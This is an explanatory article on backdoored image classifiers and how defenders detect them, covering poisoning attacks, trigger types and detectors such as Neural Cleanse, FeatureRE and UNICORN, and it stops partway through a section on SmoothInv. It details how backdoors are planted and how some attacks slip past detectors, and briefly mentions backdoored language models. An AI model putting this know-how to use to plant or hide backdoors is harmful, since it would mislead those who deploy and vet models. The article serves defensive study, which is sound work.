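# Detecting backdoored models by trigger inversion, prediction confidence and image purification

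## How a backdoor works and what a defender can see

A backdoor, often called a trojan, is hidden behaviour in a machine-learning model that appears only when an input carries a trigger, a pattern or change that an attacker chose beforehand. The model works normally on every other input. Most research concerns image classifiers, neural networks that take in a picture and return one label from a fixed list, usually with a probability for each label. The attacker picks one label as the target, and the backdoored classifier assigns it to almost any picture that carries the trigger.

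*Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) compares a backdoor to a secret password that a programmer has built into a login system. The system works properly for anyone who doesn't use the password, and ordinary testing will not reveal it. A neural network is harder to check than a login system because it has no source code to read, only weights, which are often millions of numbers set by training.

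### Planting a backdoor

Attackers usually plant a backdoor through data poisoning. They add altered examples to the training data, and the model learns the backdoor during normal training. In *Neural Cleanse* (2019), Wang, Yao and colleagues did this with a dataset of German traffic signs, which had 43 classes and about 35,000 training pictures of 32 by 32 pixels. They picked a target label at random, stamped a white square of 4 by 4 pixels into the bottom right corner of some of the pictures, and gave all the stamped pictures that label. Across their experiments, poisoned samples made up 10 to 20% of the training data. The trained model put 97.40% of stamped test pictures into the target class. It classified 96.51% of pictures without the square correctly, compared with 96.83% for a model trained on clean data.

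Training adjusts the weights to reduce the error over all examples, including the poisoned ones. The stamped pictures show many different signs and share little except the square and the label, so the model can easily match their labels by treating the square as decisive. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), who introduced this attack in *BadNets*, examined a backdoored traffic-sign network and found three groups of neurons in a late layer that became active only when the trigger was present. A buyer who tests the model on clean pictures never activates those neurons and sees a good score.

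The attacker often needs far less poison. Chen and colleagues added around 50 poisoned pictures to a face-recognition training set of some 600,000, and the model then assigned the target label to more than 90% of triggered inputs. An attacker can also plant a backdoor without poisoning the data. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of the US government's TrojAI programme on backdoor detection, lists editing the weights directly and building the backdoor into the network's architecture.

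Some backdoors have more than one target. Gu and colleagues also trained a handwritten-digit classifier in which the trigger raised every predicted digit by one, so that a 3 was classified as a 4. Other attackers make the trigger work only on images of one class, or plant several triggers with several targets. A common way to detect backdoors is to look for one odd label among many normal ones, but no label stands out if every label is a target.

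A backdoor is easy to confuse with an adversarial example, a picture altered slightly so that a model gets it wrong. An adversarial example needs no tampering with the model because it exploits a weakness that training left by accident. Typically, an adversarial change is also made for one picture and fails on others, while a trigger works on any picture, a contrast drawn by Wang and colleagues. But Gu and colleagues had already pointed to universal adversarial perturbations, single patterns that make many different pictures go wrong in models nobody has tampered with. The reliable difference is where the weakness came from, which a defender can't observe. A search for a pattern that pushes many pictures to one label may well find one in a clean model, so the defender needs further reason to call it a planted trigger.

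### What a trigger can look like

The white square is a patch trigger, a small fixed pattern that replaces the pixels in one spot. A patch trigger can also be a physical object. Gu and colleagues stuck a yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and their backdoored model classified the sign as a speed limit sign with 95% confidence.

Ordinary objects can also serve as triggers. In *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, Wenger, Passanati and colleagues (2020) photographed ten volunteers wearing seven kinds of item, including sunglasses, a bandana and face stickers. With a quarter of the training photos poisoned, six of the seven items activated the backdoor at least 98% of the time in one standard face-recognition network. Clip-on earrings worked only 69% of the time, apparently because such models rely little on the edge of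 the face. In *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks*, Raj, Pal and Arora (2025) tried to identify the accessory used as a trigger, such as green sunglasses or a red hat. The right one was among their top five guesses 74% of the time, compared with 56% for brute-force search.

A blended trigger covers the whole picture faintly. Chen and colleagues computed each new pixel as

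α · k + (1 − α) · x

where x is the original pixel, k is the matching pixel of a second image (they used a Hello Kitty cartoon and a square of random noise), and α is the share given to the second image. A small α keeps the pattern hard to notice in the training data. The attacker can turn α up later, when using the backdoor, since a stronger pattern succeeds more often.

Three later attacks also spread the change over the picture but make it look natural or nearly invisible:

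- Reflection: Liu, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Reflection Backdoor*, add a second image as though the camera had caught it in a pane of glass. They poison only pictures that already belong to the target class and leave the labels alone, so a person who checks the labels finds nothing wrong.
- Warping: Nguyen and Tran (2021), in *WaNet*, add no content. They bend the whole picture slightly and smoothly, always in the same way. People who inspected the results were fooled by 38.6% of the warped pictures, and by no more than 8.7% for any of four older triggers.
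- Frequency: Wang, Yao and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Attack through Frequency Domain*, rewrite the colour information as a sum of wave patterns from coarse to fine, strengthen one medium and one fine wave, and convert back. The result is a tiny change scattered over the whole picture. On average the attack succeeded 98.78% of the time and cost the model 0.56% of its accuracy on clean inputs.

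Researchers developed these attacks in direct response to the first defences. Nguyen and Tran observed that all the earlier methods they reviewed relied on the trigger being a patch.

### Measuring an attack and a defence

In a hypothetical test, a backdoored model classifies 100 photographs of traffic signs, none from the target class. It labels 96 of them correctly, so its clean accuracy (CA) is 96%. When the white square is added to all 100 photographs, the model assigns 97 of them to the target label, so its attack success rate (ASR) is 97%.

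Suppose a defender blurs every picture before passing it to the model. Of the 100 stamped pictures, the model still gives 8 the target label, but it gives 80 their true label and 12 another wrong label. The ASR has fallen to 8%. The poisoned accuracy (PA), the share of triggered inputs that get their true label once the defence is in place, is 80%. The model now gets 91 of the unstamped pictures right, so blurring has also lowered CA from 96% to 91%.

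A low ASR doesn't show that a defence works unless the other two figures are also reported. Replacing every image with a grey rectangle would probably reduce the ASR to zero, but it would also make the classifier useless.

Detectors need a different measure because most give each case a suspicion score without setting an alarm threshold. If 50 of the 100 photographs are stamped and 50 are clean, there are 50 × 50 = 2,500 possible pairs of one stamped and one clean picture. If the stamped picture has the higher score in 2,250 of those pairs, the detector's AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is 2,250 / 2,500 = 0.9. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The same calculation works with backdoored and clean models in place of the pictures.

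A detector with a high AUROC can still raise many false alarms. For example, a detector might catch 90% of triggered inputs and wrongly flag 5% of clean ones. If one input in a thousand carries a trigger, then out of 100,000 inputs it will catch 90 attacks and raise about 5,000 false alarms.

### Three jobs for a defence

A defender who receives a finished model can try to judge the model, judge each input, or clean each input.

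In model-level detection, the defender judges the model before anyone relies on it and can reject it if it seems backdoored. This is difficult because the defender has to find signs of a trigger without having any examples of one. Wang and colleagues built Neural Cleanse to do this.

Input-level detection checks inputs while the model is in use. *SCALE-UP* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2023) does this for users who can only query a deployed model. One advantage is that during an attack, the image being checked contains the trigger. But the check has to run on every input, and it offers no protection until someone turns it on.

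Purification cleans inputs without the defender having to decide whether the model is backdoored or a picture contains a trigger. *Black-box Backdoor Defense via Zero-shot Image Purification* (Shi, Du and colleagues, 2023) proposes altering each picture so that a trigger stops working while the content stays recognisable. Because clean pictures are altered too, any report on such a method should include clean accuracy (CA).

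Other defenses against backdoors include filtering the training set before training and repairing the weights afterwards. Filtering doesn't help someone who receives a model that a third party has already trained.

### What the defender can reach

That last situation is now normal. Reese and colleagues note that AI development relies heavily on public data and third-party pre-trained models, and that no single organisation can practically vet all of it. A defender's options depend a good deal on how they obtained the model.

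Someone who downloads a model has its weights but usually lacks the training data and a clean original for comparison. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) assumes a more limited user, who downloads a fine-tuned language model from a public repository but can only send it prompts and read the answers. This reasonably describes many users' skills and tools, even though they have the weights on their own disks.

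Someone who rents a model through an online interface has less information to work with. *BBCaL* (2025) describes such a defender, who sees only inputs and predicted labels. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *STEP*, a detector for speech models, say that most commercial prediction interfaces normally return only the label. Language model interfaces usually return a little more. According to *ConfGuard* (2025), most give probabilities for the few most likely next tokens (words or pieces of words), but not for the whole vocabulary.

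Four levels of access cover most of the cases:

| Access | What the defender has | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The examples used in training, usually together with the model | Looking for poisoned samples, or for labels whose examples behave oddly |
| White-box | The weights, and so the ability to compute gradients | Calculating which change to each pixel would push a picture towards a given label |
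| Score | Queries that return the probability of each class | Estimating those changes from small shifts in probability, over many queries |
| Label-only | Queries that return just the predicted class | Noticing whether a change flips the label |

The gradient in the second row makes white-box access so valuable because one calculation gives the direction in which to alter every pixel. With scores, the defender can approximate the gradient by changing the picture slightly and watching how the probabilities move. With labels alone, most small changes have no visible effect, because the label changes only when the picture crosses the boundary between two classes. Guo, Li and Liu (2021), in *AEVA*, a label-only method for judging whole models, explain that estimating a gradient from labels requires starting close to that boundary, and that a defender searching for an unknown trigger can rarely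 do so.

A defender may need clean examples as well as access to the model, and a claim of minimal access can leave them out. The AEVA defender sees only labels but also has 40 validation images for each class. Wang and colleagues need a set of harmless recordings as a reference. *Detecting Backdoors During the Inference Stage Based on Corruption Robustness* (2023) argues that earlier tests of single inputs are impractical because they require white-box access, class scores or extra clean data, and proposes a test meant to need none of these.

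### Two meanings of "black-box"

"Black-box" can describe either the attacker's access or the defender's, and the literature uses it for both. *Inspecting Prediction Confidence for Detecting Black-Box Backdoor Attacks* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2024) uses it for an attacker who spreads poisoned data but has no access to the training process or the model. The defender in that paper has both the model and its training data. Shi and colleagues also use the word in their title, but for a defender who can only send queries. Someone who rents a model therefore can't use the first method, although the titles could make the two seem like alternatives.

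Papers use different labels even for the same attacker. Chen and colleagues call an attacker who can only poison the data "black-box", because this attacker knows nothing about the model. Wang and colleagues, writing about speech, call that attacker "gray-box". Reese and colleagues associate data poisoning with "white-box" access, because the attacker can manipulate the training set.

"Black-box" also has more than one meaning when applied to defenders. *ConfGuard* uses it for a defender who can read the probability of the top output token, while Guo and colleagues use it for one who gets only the final label. Guo and colleagues also criticize an earlier "black-box" detector that still needed the model's weights to train a second network.

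The simplest remedy is to use "black-box attack" only for attacks by someone who can poison data but has no access to the training process or the model, and to describe the defender by level of access. Nguyen and Tran's warping attack requires control over training, so it is not a black-box attack in this sense. Wang and colleagues left it out of their tests for that reason, so their detection results provide no direct evidence about warping.

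## Neural Cleanse: finding the smallest patch that changes every prediction

For each label, Neural Cleanse searches for the smallest patch that makes the model give that label to almost any picture. If one label needs a much smaller patch than the rest, the model is probably backdoored and that label is probably the target. Most later trigger inversion methods build on this one, as Tao (2022) observes in *Better Trigger Inversion Optimization in Backdoor Scanning*.

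The defender needs white-box access, a set of correctly labelled clean pictures and a graphics processor, but not the training data. Wang and colleagues ran their main tests with training pictures, then repeated them with half of the test pictures and separated backdoored models from clean ones just as well.

### Searching for a patch

The search describes a patch with two grids of numbers. The pattern, Δ, holds a colour for every pixel. The mask, m, holds a number from 0 to 1 for every pixel, which sets how strongly the pattern covers the picture at that point. Stamping the patch onto a picture x gives

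x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · Δ

for each pixel. Where m is 0 the original colour stays, where m is 1 the pattern replaces it, and in between the two colours mix. The formula for a blended trigger had a single α for the whole picture, and m is in effect a separate α for each pixel. The white square on the traffic signs corresponds to a mask with sixteen 1s, zeros everywhere else, and a white pattern. Real patch triggers need only 0 and 1, but the search needs the values in between because gradient descent works by small, smooth changes.

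The size of a patch is the sum of the values in its mask. This sum is called the L1 norm and written |m|. For a solid patch, it is the number of pixels the patch covers, so the white square has size 16.

To test a label y, the search adjusts m and Δ to make the following sum as small as possible over the clean pictures:

ℓ(y, f(x′)) + λ · |m|

Here f(x′) is the model's output for the stamped picture, and ℓ is the cross-entropy loss, which falls as the model gives y a higher probability. The other term grows with the patch's size, and λ sets how much that term counts relative to the loss. Gradient descent changes only the patch, not the model's weights, and the same patch has to work on every picture.

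A fixed λ would be hard to choose, because a value that is too low produces a huge patch and one that is too high shrinks the patch until it no longer works. Wang and colleagues therefore adjust λ during the search so that the patch changes more than 99% of the clean pictures to label y. The published code for this step, *visualizer.py* (Wang, 2018), starts λ at zero, so the search first finds any patch that works, however large. After ten consecutive steps with at least 99% success, the code raises λ to its initial nonzero value. It then multiplies λ by 1.5 after ten steps in a row that reach 99%, and divides it by about 1.8 after ten in a row that don't. It keeps the smallest mask that reached 99% and stops once 20 steps in a row have failed to shrink that mask by more than 1%.

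Because of this schedule, a high success rate doesn't indicate whether a label is a target, so only the size of the patch can distinguish targets from other labels. *CLIP-Inspector* (2026) applied Neural Cleanse to CLIP, a model that matches pictures to text, and got patches with success rates of around 99% or more for both clean and backdoored classes.

The search doesn't always find the smallest patch. Tao points out that multiplying the mask by the pattern can trap gradient descent in a local minimum, even when a smaller patch exists. Tao's method drops the mask and minimises the pixel changes directly.

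### Why a target label should need a smaller patch

A single patch usually needs a lot of pixels to make a clean model classify every traffic sign as a stop sign. It has to outweigh whatever else the image shows, such as the digits on a speed limit sign, the arrow on a turn sign or the shape of a yield sign.

A backdoored model has learned a shortcut. The attacker's trigger already sends nearly every picture to the target label, so the smallest patch with that effect can hardly be larger than the trigger. Wang and colleagues write this as

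δ(t) ≤ |T| ≪ δ(i) for every other label i

where δ(i) is the size of the smallest patch that sends all pictures to label i, t is the target label and |T| is the size of the trigger.

The size δ(t) is at most |T| because the trigger itself changes any input's prediction to t. Neural Cleanse also assumes that |T| is far smaller than the patches needed for the other labels. This holds if the attacker chose a small trigger to avoid notice and no other label can be reached with a similarly small patch.

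Universal adversarial perturbations show that clean models can have such shortcuts too. In *Pick your Poison* (2023), searches found patches with near-perfect success for classes that nobody had backdoored. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the recovered "trigger" for the airplane class looked like an airplane.

### From patch sizes to a verdict

Once the search has run for every label, the defender has a list of patch sizes and must decide whether the smallest is suspiciously small. Suppose a model with ten labels gives these sizes:

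15, 52, 55, 58, 60, 61, 63, 66, 70, 74

The median is halfway between 60 and 61, or 60.5. The distances from the median, in order of size, are 0.5, 0.5, 2.5, 2.5, 5.5, 5.5, 8.5, 9.5, 13.5 and 45.5. The median of those distances, called the median absolute deviation (MAD), is 5.5.

The anomaly index of a label is its distance from the median divided by 1.4826 times the MAD. The constant makes the scaled MAD equal to the standard deviation when the values follow a normal distribution. For the label with size 15, the index is

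45.5 / (1.4826 × 5.5) = 45.5 / 8.15 ≈ 5.6

Wang and colleagues flag a label if its index is above 2 and its patch is smaller than the median. In this example, the patch must be smaller than about 44, so only the label with size 15 is flagged. The label with size 74 has an index of about 1.7, and it wouldn't be flagged even with a higher one, because an unusually large patch isn't a sign of a backdoor.

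The ordinary standard deviation would work less well because the outlier inflates it. The ten sizes have a mean of 57.4 and a standard deviation of about 15.5, which puts the suspicious label only 2.7 standard deviations from the mean. The median and the MAD would hardly change if the suspicious label's size were 5 or 45 instead of 15.

The index needs a reasonable number of labels. Qiu, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures*, proved that it can't work with two. The median is then halfway between the two patch sizes, so the distance from each size to the median equals the MAD. The index is therefore always 1 / 1.4826, or about 0.67, so Neural Cleanse classifies every two-class model as clean.

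### Six backdoored models and their clean twins

Wang and colleagues tested six backdoored models. They made four themselves by adding a white square, covering roughly 1% of the picture, to part of the training data, as in the traffic-sign attack. Of these four, one classifies handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset, 10 labels), one classifies traffic signs (43 labels) and two recognize faces (PubFig, 65 labels, and YouTube Face, 1,283 labels).

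The other two were face-recognition models with 2,622 labels, shared by the inventors of a different technique called Trojan Attack. This attacker doesn't need the original training data. They pick a few neurons in a trained model, design a trigger that strongly activates them, and retrain the model to link those neurons to the target label. The trigger was a coloured square in the Trojan Square model and text with a symbol in the Trojan Watermark model, and each covered 7% of the picture.

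All six backdoored models had an anomaly index above 3, while clean models of the same design were all below 2. Neural Cleanse flagged only the true target label in four of the backdoored models. It also flagged the target in the other two, but wrongly flagged 23 more labels on YouTube Face and one more on Trojan Square.

The 23 false flags are not surprising for a model with 1,283 labels. If the patch sizes followed a normal distribution, about 2.3% of them, or 29, would be small enough to cross the threshold by chance. Chance may not be the full explanation, though, since the clean twin has just as many labels and none of them crossed the threshold. Wang and colleagues argue that the false flags do little harm, because these labels really are easier to reach than the others and repairing them lowered accuracy by less than 1%.

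The search also takes longer when a model has more labels. With one graphics processor, it took an average of 14.6 seconds per label on YouTube Face, or 5.2 hours for all 1,283 labels. It would have taken up to 17 days on the much larger Trojan Attack models.

The search finds a rough answer early and spends most of its steps refining it, so Wang and colleagues saved time by running the full search on only some of the labels. They ranked the labels by patch size after each round and stopped when the list of the 100 smallest had stabilized, which took about ten rounds and 35 minutes. They then ran the full search on those 100 labels, and on another 100 picked at random to estimate the normal spread of sizes. The whole process took 1.3 hours. The model's index barely changed, from 3.91 with the full search to 3.92, and the number of false flags fell from 23 to 9.

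These results date from 2019 and cover only six pairs of models, none with more than 16 layers. *Stealthy Backdoors as Compression Artifacts* (2021) found that a threshold of 2 sometimes produces very high false positive rates, and reported how well the index ranks backdoored models above clean ones instead of using a fixed threshold.

Qiu and colleagues tested Neural Cleanse on deeper networks, using its original code and a small fixed trigger patch that should have been easy to find. The patch covered 3.5% of the picture and had an attack success rate of over 99%. They trained a clean and a backdoored version of four designs, with 19 to 152 layers, on each of two datasets. Neural Cleanse classified both models correctly in only one of the eight pairs. It flagged both models in two pairs and passed both in the other five. As the networks got deeper, the gap between the anomaly indexes of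 the clean and backdoored models shrank, and the recovered patches looked more like the target class and less like the trigger. Qiu and colleagues still judged Neural Cleanse the most robust of the three detectors they examined.

### Recovered triggers and true triggers

The search also produces a patch, and the table compares its size with that of the attacker's trigger. The last column shows how much the two activate the same neurons. To calculate this, Wang and colleagues took the 1% of neurons in the second-to-last layer that mattered most for each, then divided the number the two sets share by the number in either set.

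| Model | Size of true trigger | Size of recovered trigger | Overlap in neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 16 | 12.00 | 0.81 |
| Traffic signs | 16 | 14.71 | 0.89 |
| YouTube Face | 25 | 22.79 | 0.58 |
| PubFig | 576 | 171.11 | 0.78 |
| Trojan Square | 3,481 | 311.24 | 0.10 |
| Trojan Watermark | 3,598 | 574.24 | 0.12 |

For the four models with a white square, the recovered patch appeared in the right corner and looked roughly like the square. Some pixels were missing, and in the colour models many pixels weren't white. Wang and colleagues explain that a model may not learn the trigger's exact shape and colour during training, so a slightly different patch can activate the backdoor more effectively. They add that the size penalty removes any pixel that isn't needed to activate the backdoor. On PubFig it removed most of them, leaving a patch of size 171 that still activated the backdoor,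 compared with 576 pixels in the original square.

The Trojan Attack models gave a very different result. On Trojan Square, the recovered patch looked nothing like the real trigger, was less than a tenth of its size and appeared in a different part of the image. The two patches also shared few of their most important neurons. Yet across all six models, the recovered patches worked at least as well as the attackers' triggers, with success rates above 97.5% compared with above 97.0%.

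Trigger inversion finds a patch that changes the model's predictions, but it may not be the trigger the attacker chose. A defender who recovers a green smudge in the top left corner can't conclude that the attacker will use a green smudge, or anything in that corner.

Sun, Agarwal and Kolter (2020), in *Poisoned classifiers are not only backdoored, they are fundamentally broken*, came to the same view by testing whether an attacker who had only the model could use another person's backdoor. They added a denoising step to make the model harder to fool with tiny changes, then altered pictures until this version misclassified them. The altered pictures contained visible blotches of colour. Patches cropped from these blotches, or filled with their colours, worked as triggers on other pictures, and some succeeded more often than the original trigger. The same procedure failed on clean classifiers,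 which suggests that poisoning had created the weakness.

A defender can detect the backdoor without guessing the attacker's pattern, because any small patch that changes every prediction reveals the backdoor. Repair is less certain, because a model can stop responding to the recovered patch and still respond to the real trigger.

### Repairing a model with the recovered trigger

Wang and colleagues used the recovered trigger to filter incoming pictures, remove neurons from the model and retrain it. They judged each repair against the attacker's original trigger, which a real defender wouldn't have.

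The filter averages an incoming picture's activation of the neurons that respond most to the recovered trigger, and rejects the picture if that average is too high. With a threshold that rejects 5% of clean pictures, it missed fewer than 2% of triggered pictures on the four models with a white square trigger. It missed 4.3% and 28.5% on the two Trojan Attack models, because their original triggers activate a largely different set of neurons from the recovered ones.

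Pruning sets the output of suspicious neurons to zero, starting with those that react most to the recovered trigger. In the traffic-sign model, pruning 30% of the neurons in the second-to-last layer brought the ASR down to nearly zero and lowered CA by about 5 percentage points. The top 1% of neurons were enough to activate the backdoor, but many more had to be pruned because others can take over when those are gone. The YouTube Face model lost more accuracy, with CA falling from 97.55% to 81.4%, because its second-to-last layer has only 160 neurons and many of them serve both the backdoor and normal recognition. Pruning an earlier layer avoided this loss. In all four models with a white square, it brought the ASR below 1% and lowered CA by less than 0.8 points.

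On Trojan Square, pruning 30% of the neurons cut the success rate of the recovered trigger to 10.1%, but the attacker's trigger still worked 87.3% of the time. A defender who could test only with the recovered trigger would have thought the repair had mostly worked.

Unlearning gave better results. Wang and colleagues took a 10% sample of the clean training data (or all of it for PubFig, which has little), stamped the recovered trigger on a fifth of those pictures and kept the correct labels. They trained the model on this set for one pass so that it learned to ignore the trigger. As a control, they did the same with clean pictures only.

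| Model | ASR before | ASR after unlearning | ASR after training on clean pictures only | CA before | CA after unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.90% | 0.57% | 93.37% | 98.54% | 97.69% |
| Traffic signs | 97.40% | 0.14% | 95.69% | 96.51% | 92.91% |
| YouTube Face | 97.20% | 6.70% | 95.10% | 97.50% | 97.90% |
| PubFig | 97.03% | 6.09% | 93.30% | 95.69% | 97.38% |
| Trojan Square | 99.90% | 3.70% | 10.91% | 70.80% | 79.20% |
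| Trojan Watermark | 97.60% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 71.40% | 78.80% |

In the four models with a white square, the control of training on clean pictures alone barely affected the backdoor, so the repair was due to the recovered trigger. In the Trojan Attack models, a little ordinary training accounted for most or all of the repair, because those backdoors depend on a few specially tuned neurons that any further training disturbs. This training also restored some of the normal accuracy lost in the attack.

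Later work casts doubt on whether a low ASR means that the backdoor is gone. In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) tested unlearning with the attacker's true trigger, the best case for a defender. For most attacks, that trigger's success rate fell to about chance. They then looked for other inputs that would activate the same backdoor. They took the average difference between the model's internal activations on clean and triggered images as the backdoor's direction, and searched for small changes to an image that shifted its activations in that direction. Many of these alternative triggers still worked after unlearning.

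Two more elaborate repair methods had the same problem. On CIFAR-10, one cut the original trigger's success rate to 8–21%, but alternative triggers still succeeded 74–87% of the time.

These alternative triggers are less practical than a sticker, because the attacker needs access to the model and has to compute a new trigger for each picture. They also resemble ordinary adversarial examples. Abad and colleagues acknowledge that a high success rate alone doesn't prove that a change uses the backdoor, and argue that it does because the change matches the backdoor's direction. Their results are strong evidence that testing a repaired model with one known trigger isn't enough, but weaker evidence about how much of the original backdoor survives.

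### Three assumptions

Neural Cleanse can still catch the kind of attack it was designed for. *Rounding-Guided Backdoor Injection in Deep Learning Model Quantization* (2025) introduces an attack that plants a backdoor during a model's conversion to less precise numbers, and reports that Neural Cleanse easily detects most of the resulting models. But Neural Cleanse works only if the trigger is small, few labels are targets and one fixed pattern works on every picture, and attackers have had since 2019 to design around these conditions.

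Wang and colleagues measured the effect of trigger size by enlarging the white square on the traffic signs. Once it was larger than 14 by 14 pixels, about a fifth of the picture, the recovered patch was no smaller than those for clean labels and the index fell below 2. The largest trigger they could detect covered 39% of the picture on YouTube Face but only 18% on MNIST, where there are fewer labels and a smaller patch is enough to turn one digit into another.

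By this measure, even a faint blended trigger is large. A pattern that covers all 1,024 pixels of a small picture at a strength of 0.1 has a size of about 102, more than six times that of the solid white square. *Checkerboard* (2026) uses a faint pattern across the whole picture, and its backdoored models had anomaly indices of only 0.96 and 1.12 on two image datasets. Later inverters handle such triggers by replacing the patch with other kinds of change.

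The index also depends on most labels being clean. If five of the ten labels in the worked example had patches of size 15, the median would drop to 38, the MAD would rise to 23, and the index of each target label would fall from 5.6 to 0.67. On the traffic signs, detection became very difficult once more than 8 of the 43 labels were targets. The search still recovered a patch resembling the true trigger for each target label, so a cautious defender could inspect the patches by eye, or unlearn all of them without first determining which labels were targets. When every traffic-sign label was a target, unlearning all 43 patches cut the average ASR to 2.83%.

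An attacker can also plant several triggers for the same label. Wang and colleagues tested this with nine white squares in different positions. One run of detection and repair removed only one trigger, but three runs reduced the attack success rate of all nine to below 5%.

A trigger that works only on pictures of one class takes more computation to find. The usual search looks for a patch that works on all pictures, so the defender has to run a separate search for every pair of original and target labels. Wang and colleagues did this successfully for one such backdoor on MNIST, which has 90 pairs. YouTube Face has more than 1.6 million pairs, which would take about nine months at 14.6 seconds each. Some triggers have no fixed pattern. The warping attack by Nguyen and Tran moves pixels, so the change in colour at any point depends on the picture, and no single mask and pattern can reproduce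 it.

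## Inverting triggers that are not small patches

Neural Cleanse describes every trigger with one mask and one pattern. Each later method replaces this description with some other limit on the search, because an unlimited search can alter any image so that the model assigns it any label. All of these methods still need white-box access and at least a few clean images.

### Why a mask can't describe a warp

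Suppose, to keep the numbers simple, that a warp shifts part of a picture one pixel to the right, so that each pixel takes the brightness of its left-hand neighbour. In one picture, a certain pixel has brightness 200 and its neighbour has 10, so the warp changes the pixel from 200 to 10. In another picture the values are the other way round, and the same pixel changes from 10 to 200. A mask value m and a pattern value Δ that produced both changes would have to satisfy

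(1 − m) · 200 + m · Δ = 10

(1 − m) · 10 + m · Δ = 200

Subtracting the second line from the first gives (1 − m) · 190 = −190, so m = 2, but a mask value can't be higher than 1. A mask and pattern can only move a given pixel towards the same colour in every picture.

A patch search may still catch a warped model, though, if the model has also learned to respond to something simpler than the warp.

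### An easier search for small changes

Tao's method keeps the fixed pattern but drops the mask. It gives each pixel two adjustable numbers, b₊ for brightening and b₋ for darkening, and changes the pixel by

½ (tanh(b₊) + 1) · 255 − ½ (tanh(b₋) + 1) · 255

Tanh is an S-shaped curve that flattens out at −1 and 1, so each half of the formula flattens out at 0 and 255. The search minimises the usual cross-entropy loss plus a penalty that adds up the changes over all pixels.

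A single S-curve running from full darkening to full brightening would pass through "no change" at its steepest point, where gradient descent is unlikely to settle. With two curves, "no change" lies on a flat stretch of both, so most pixels end up unchanged, though gradient descent can still change a pixel if that helps.

The verdict still depends on the size of the inverted trigger, judged by the anomaly index. Tao put the new search into K-arm, an existing scanner built on Neural Cleanse, and tested it on 300 models from the TrojAI programme. Accuracy rose by 2% from close to 90%. More surprisingly, the new search detected the warping models that Nguyen and Tran had published for four datasets, giving them indices between 2.25 and 3.15. Neural Cleanse had given them 1.03 to 1.74, all below the threshold of 2. Tao attributes this to the models having picked up low-level features during poisoning,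 such as curly lines, which a small pattern can imitate.

A later test suggests that defenders can't rely on this. Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Reliable and Efficient Backdoor Trigger Inversion via Decoupling Benign Features*, ran Tao's method on warping models they had trained on CIFAR-10. The method identified the right target label in 16% of trials, compared with the 10% expected from guessing among ten labels.

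### Searching among the model's internal features

*Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* (Wang, Mei and colleagues, 2022) presents FeatureRE, which describes the trigger by its effect inside the model. The method splits the classifier at its last convolutional layer into part A, which turns a picture into a list of activations called features, and part B, which turns the features into a label. Wang, Mei and colleagues reasoned that a trigger works whatever else the picture shows, so the features it activates must decide the label regardless of the others. In six backdoored models, each made with a different attack, most triggered pictures had similar values on the few neurons that mattered most to the backdoor.

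Holding some features at set values and leaving the rest free defines a flat surface in the space of all features, which Wang, Mei and colleagues call a hyperplane. FeatureRE searches for that surface and for a way of altering pictures so that they land on it. An image-to-image neural network F makes the alteration, and a mask m now selects features instead of pixels. For each label y, the search minimises

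ℓ(y, B((1 − m) · a + m · t))

where a = A(x) holds the features of a clean picture and t is the average of the selected features over the altered pictures F(x). Three limits replace patch size:

- The altered picture must stay close to the original, with a mean squared difference of at most 0.15 after preprocessing.
- The selected features must be nearly the same for all altered pictures, with a standard deviation of at most 0.25.
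- The mask may select at most 5% of the features.

This can handle the warp in the worked example. F can learn to shift pixels because its output at each point depends on the surrounding pixels. The two shifted pictures have opposite changes in brightness, but if the backdoored model has learned to recognise the warp, both produce the same few activations in a late layer, which is what the second limit checks for.

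FeatureRE flags a model if the trigger it recovers for any label succeeds more than 80% of the time. Wang, Mei and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10 with 20 backdoored and 20 clean models for each of four attacks, using ten clean pictures per class. It detected all 20 models with a patch trigger, 18 with a photo filter, 18 with a warp and 19 with an input-aware trigger, which a neural network generates separately for each picture. It wrongly flagged one clean model in each test. On smaller sets of digit and traffic-sign models, where the attack used a warp, it was right 90% of the time.

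An attacker who controls training can target the hyperplane directly. When Wang, Mei and colleagues added a training term that made the trigger's features overlap with ordinary ones, FeatureRE's accuracy fell to 65%. The change also reduced the model's clean accuracy to 87.36%, compared with 94.34% for an ordinary patch attack.

The same team's next method searches for the kind of change as well as the change itself. Wang, Mei and colleagues (2023), in *UNICORN*, write a triggered picture as

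x′ = φ⁻¹((1 − m) · φ(x) + m · t)

where φ converts a picture into some other representation and φ⁻¹ converts it back. If φ does nothing, this is the mask formula from Neural Cleanse. If φ leads to a representation in which a filter or a warp amounts to a fixed change, a mask and pattern can describe that too. Two neural networks learn φ and φ⁻¹ during the search, alongside m and t.

Because this search has so much freedom, UNICORN adds more limits. Converting a picture to the new representation and back must return nearly the original, the mask may cover up to about 10% of that representation, and the altered picture must score at least 0.85 on a standard measure of visual similarity. A fourth limit serves the same purpose as FeatureRE's hyperplane. UNICORN combines the activations most affected by the trigger with the remaining activations from a different clean picture, and requires that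 the model still choose the target label. Without this requirement, the average success rate of the recovered triggers on new pictures fell from 94% to about 65% across eight attacks.

UNICORN flags a model if a recovered trigger succeeds more than 90% of the time. In tests with 20 backdoored and 20 clean models per attack, it detected 19 of the models with patch triggers, 20 with filter triggers and 18 with warping triggers, and wrongly flagged one clean model per attack. Neural Cleanse detected 19, 2 and 8, respectively. UNICORN took 2.7 times as long as Neural Cleanse.

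### Inverting from a single picture

With only one picture to work on, an ordinary search finds an adversarial example that rarely works on other pictures. Sun and Kolter (2023), in *Single Image Backdoor Inversion via Robust Smoothed Classifiers*, avoid this by searching through a smoothed version of the model. Their method, SmoothInv, adds random noise to 40 copies of the picture and averages the model's predictions:

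G(x) = (1/40) · [f(x + δ₁) + … + f(x + δ₄₀)]

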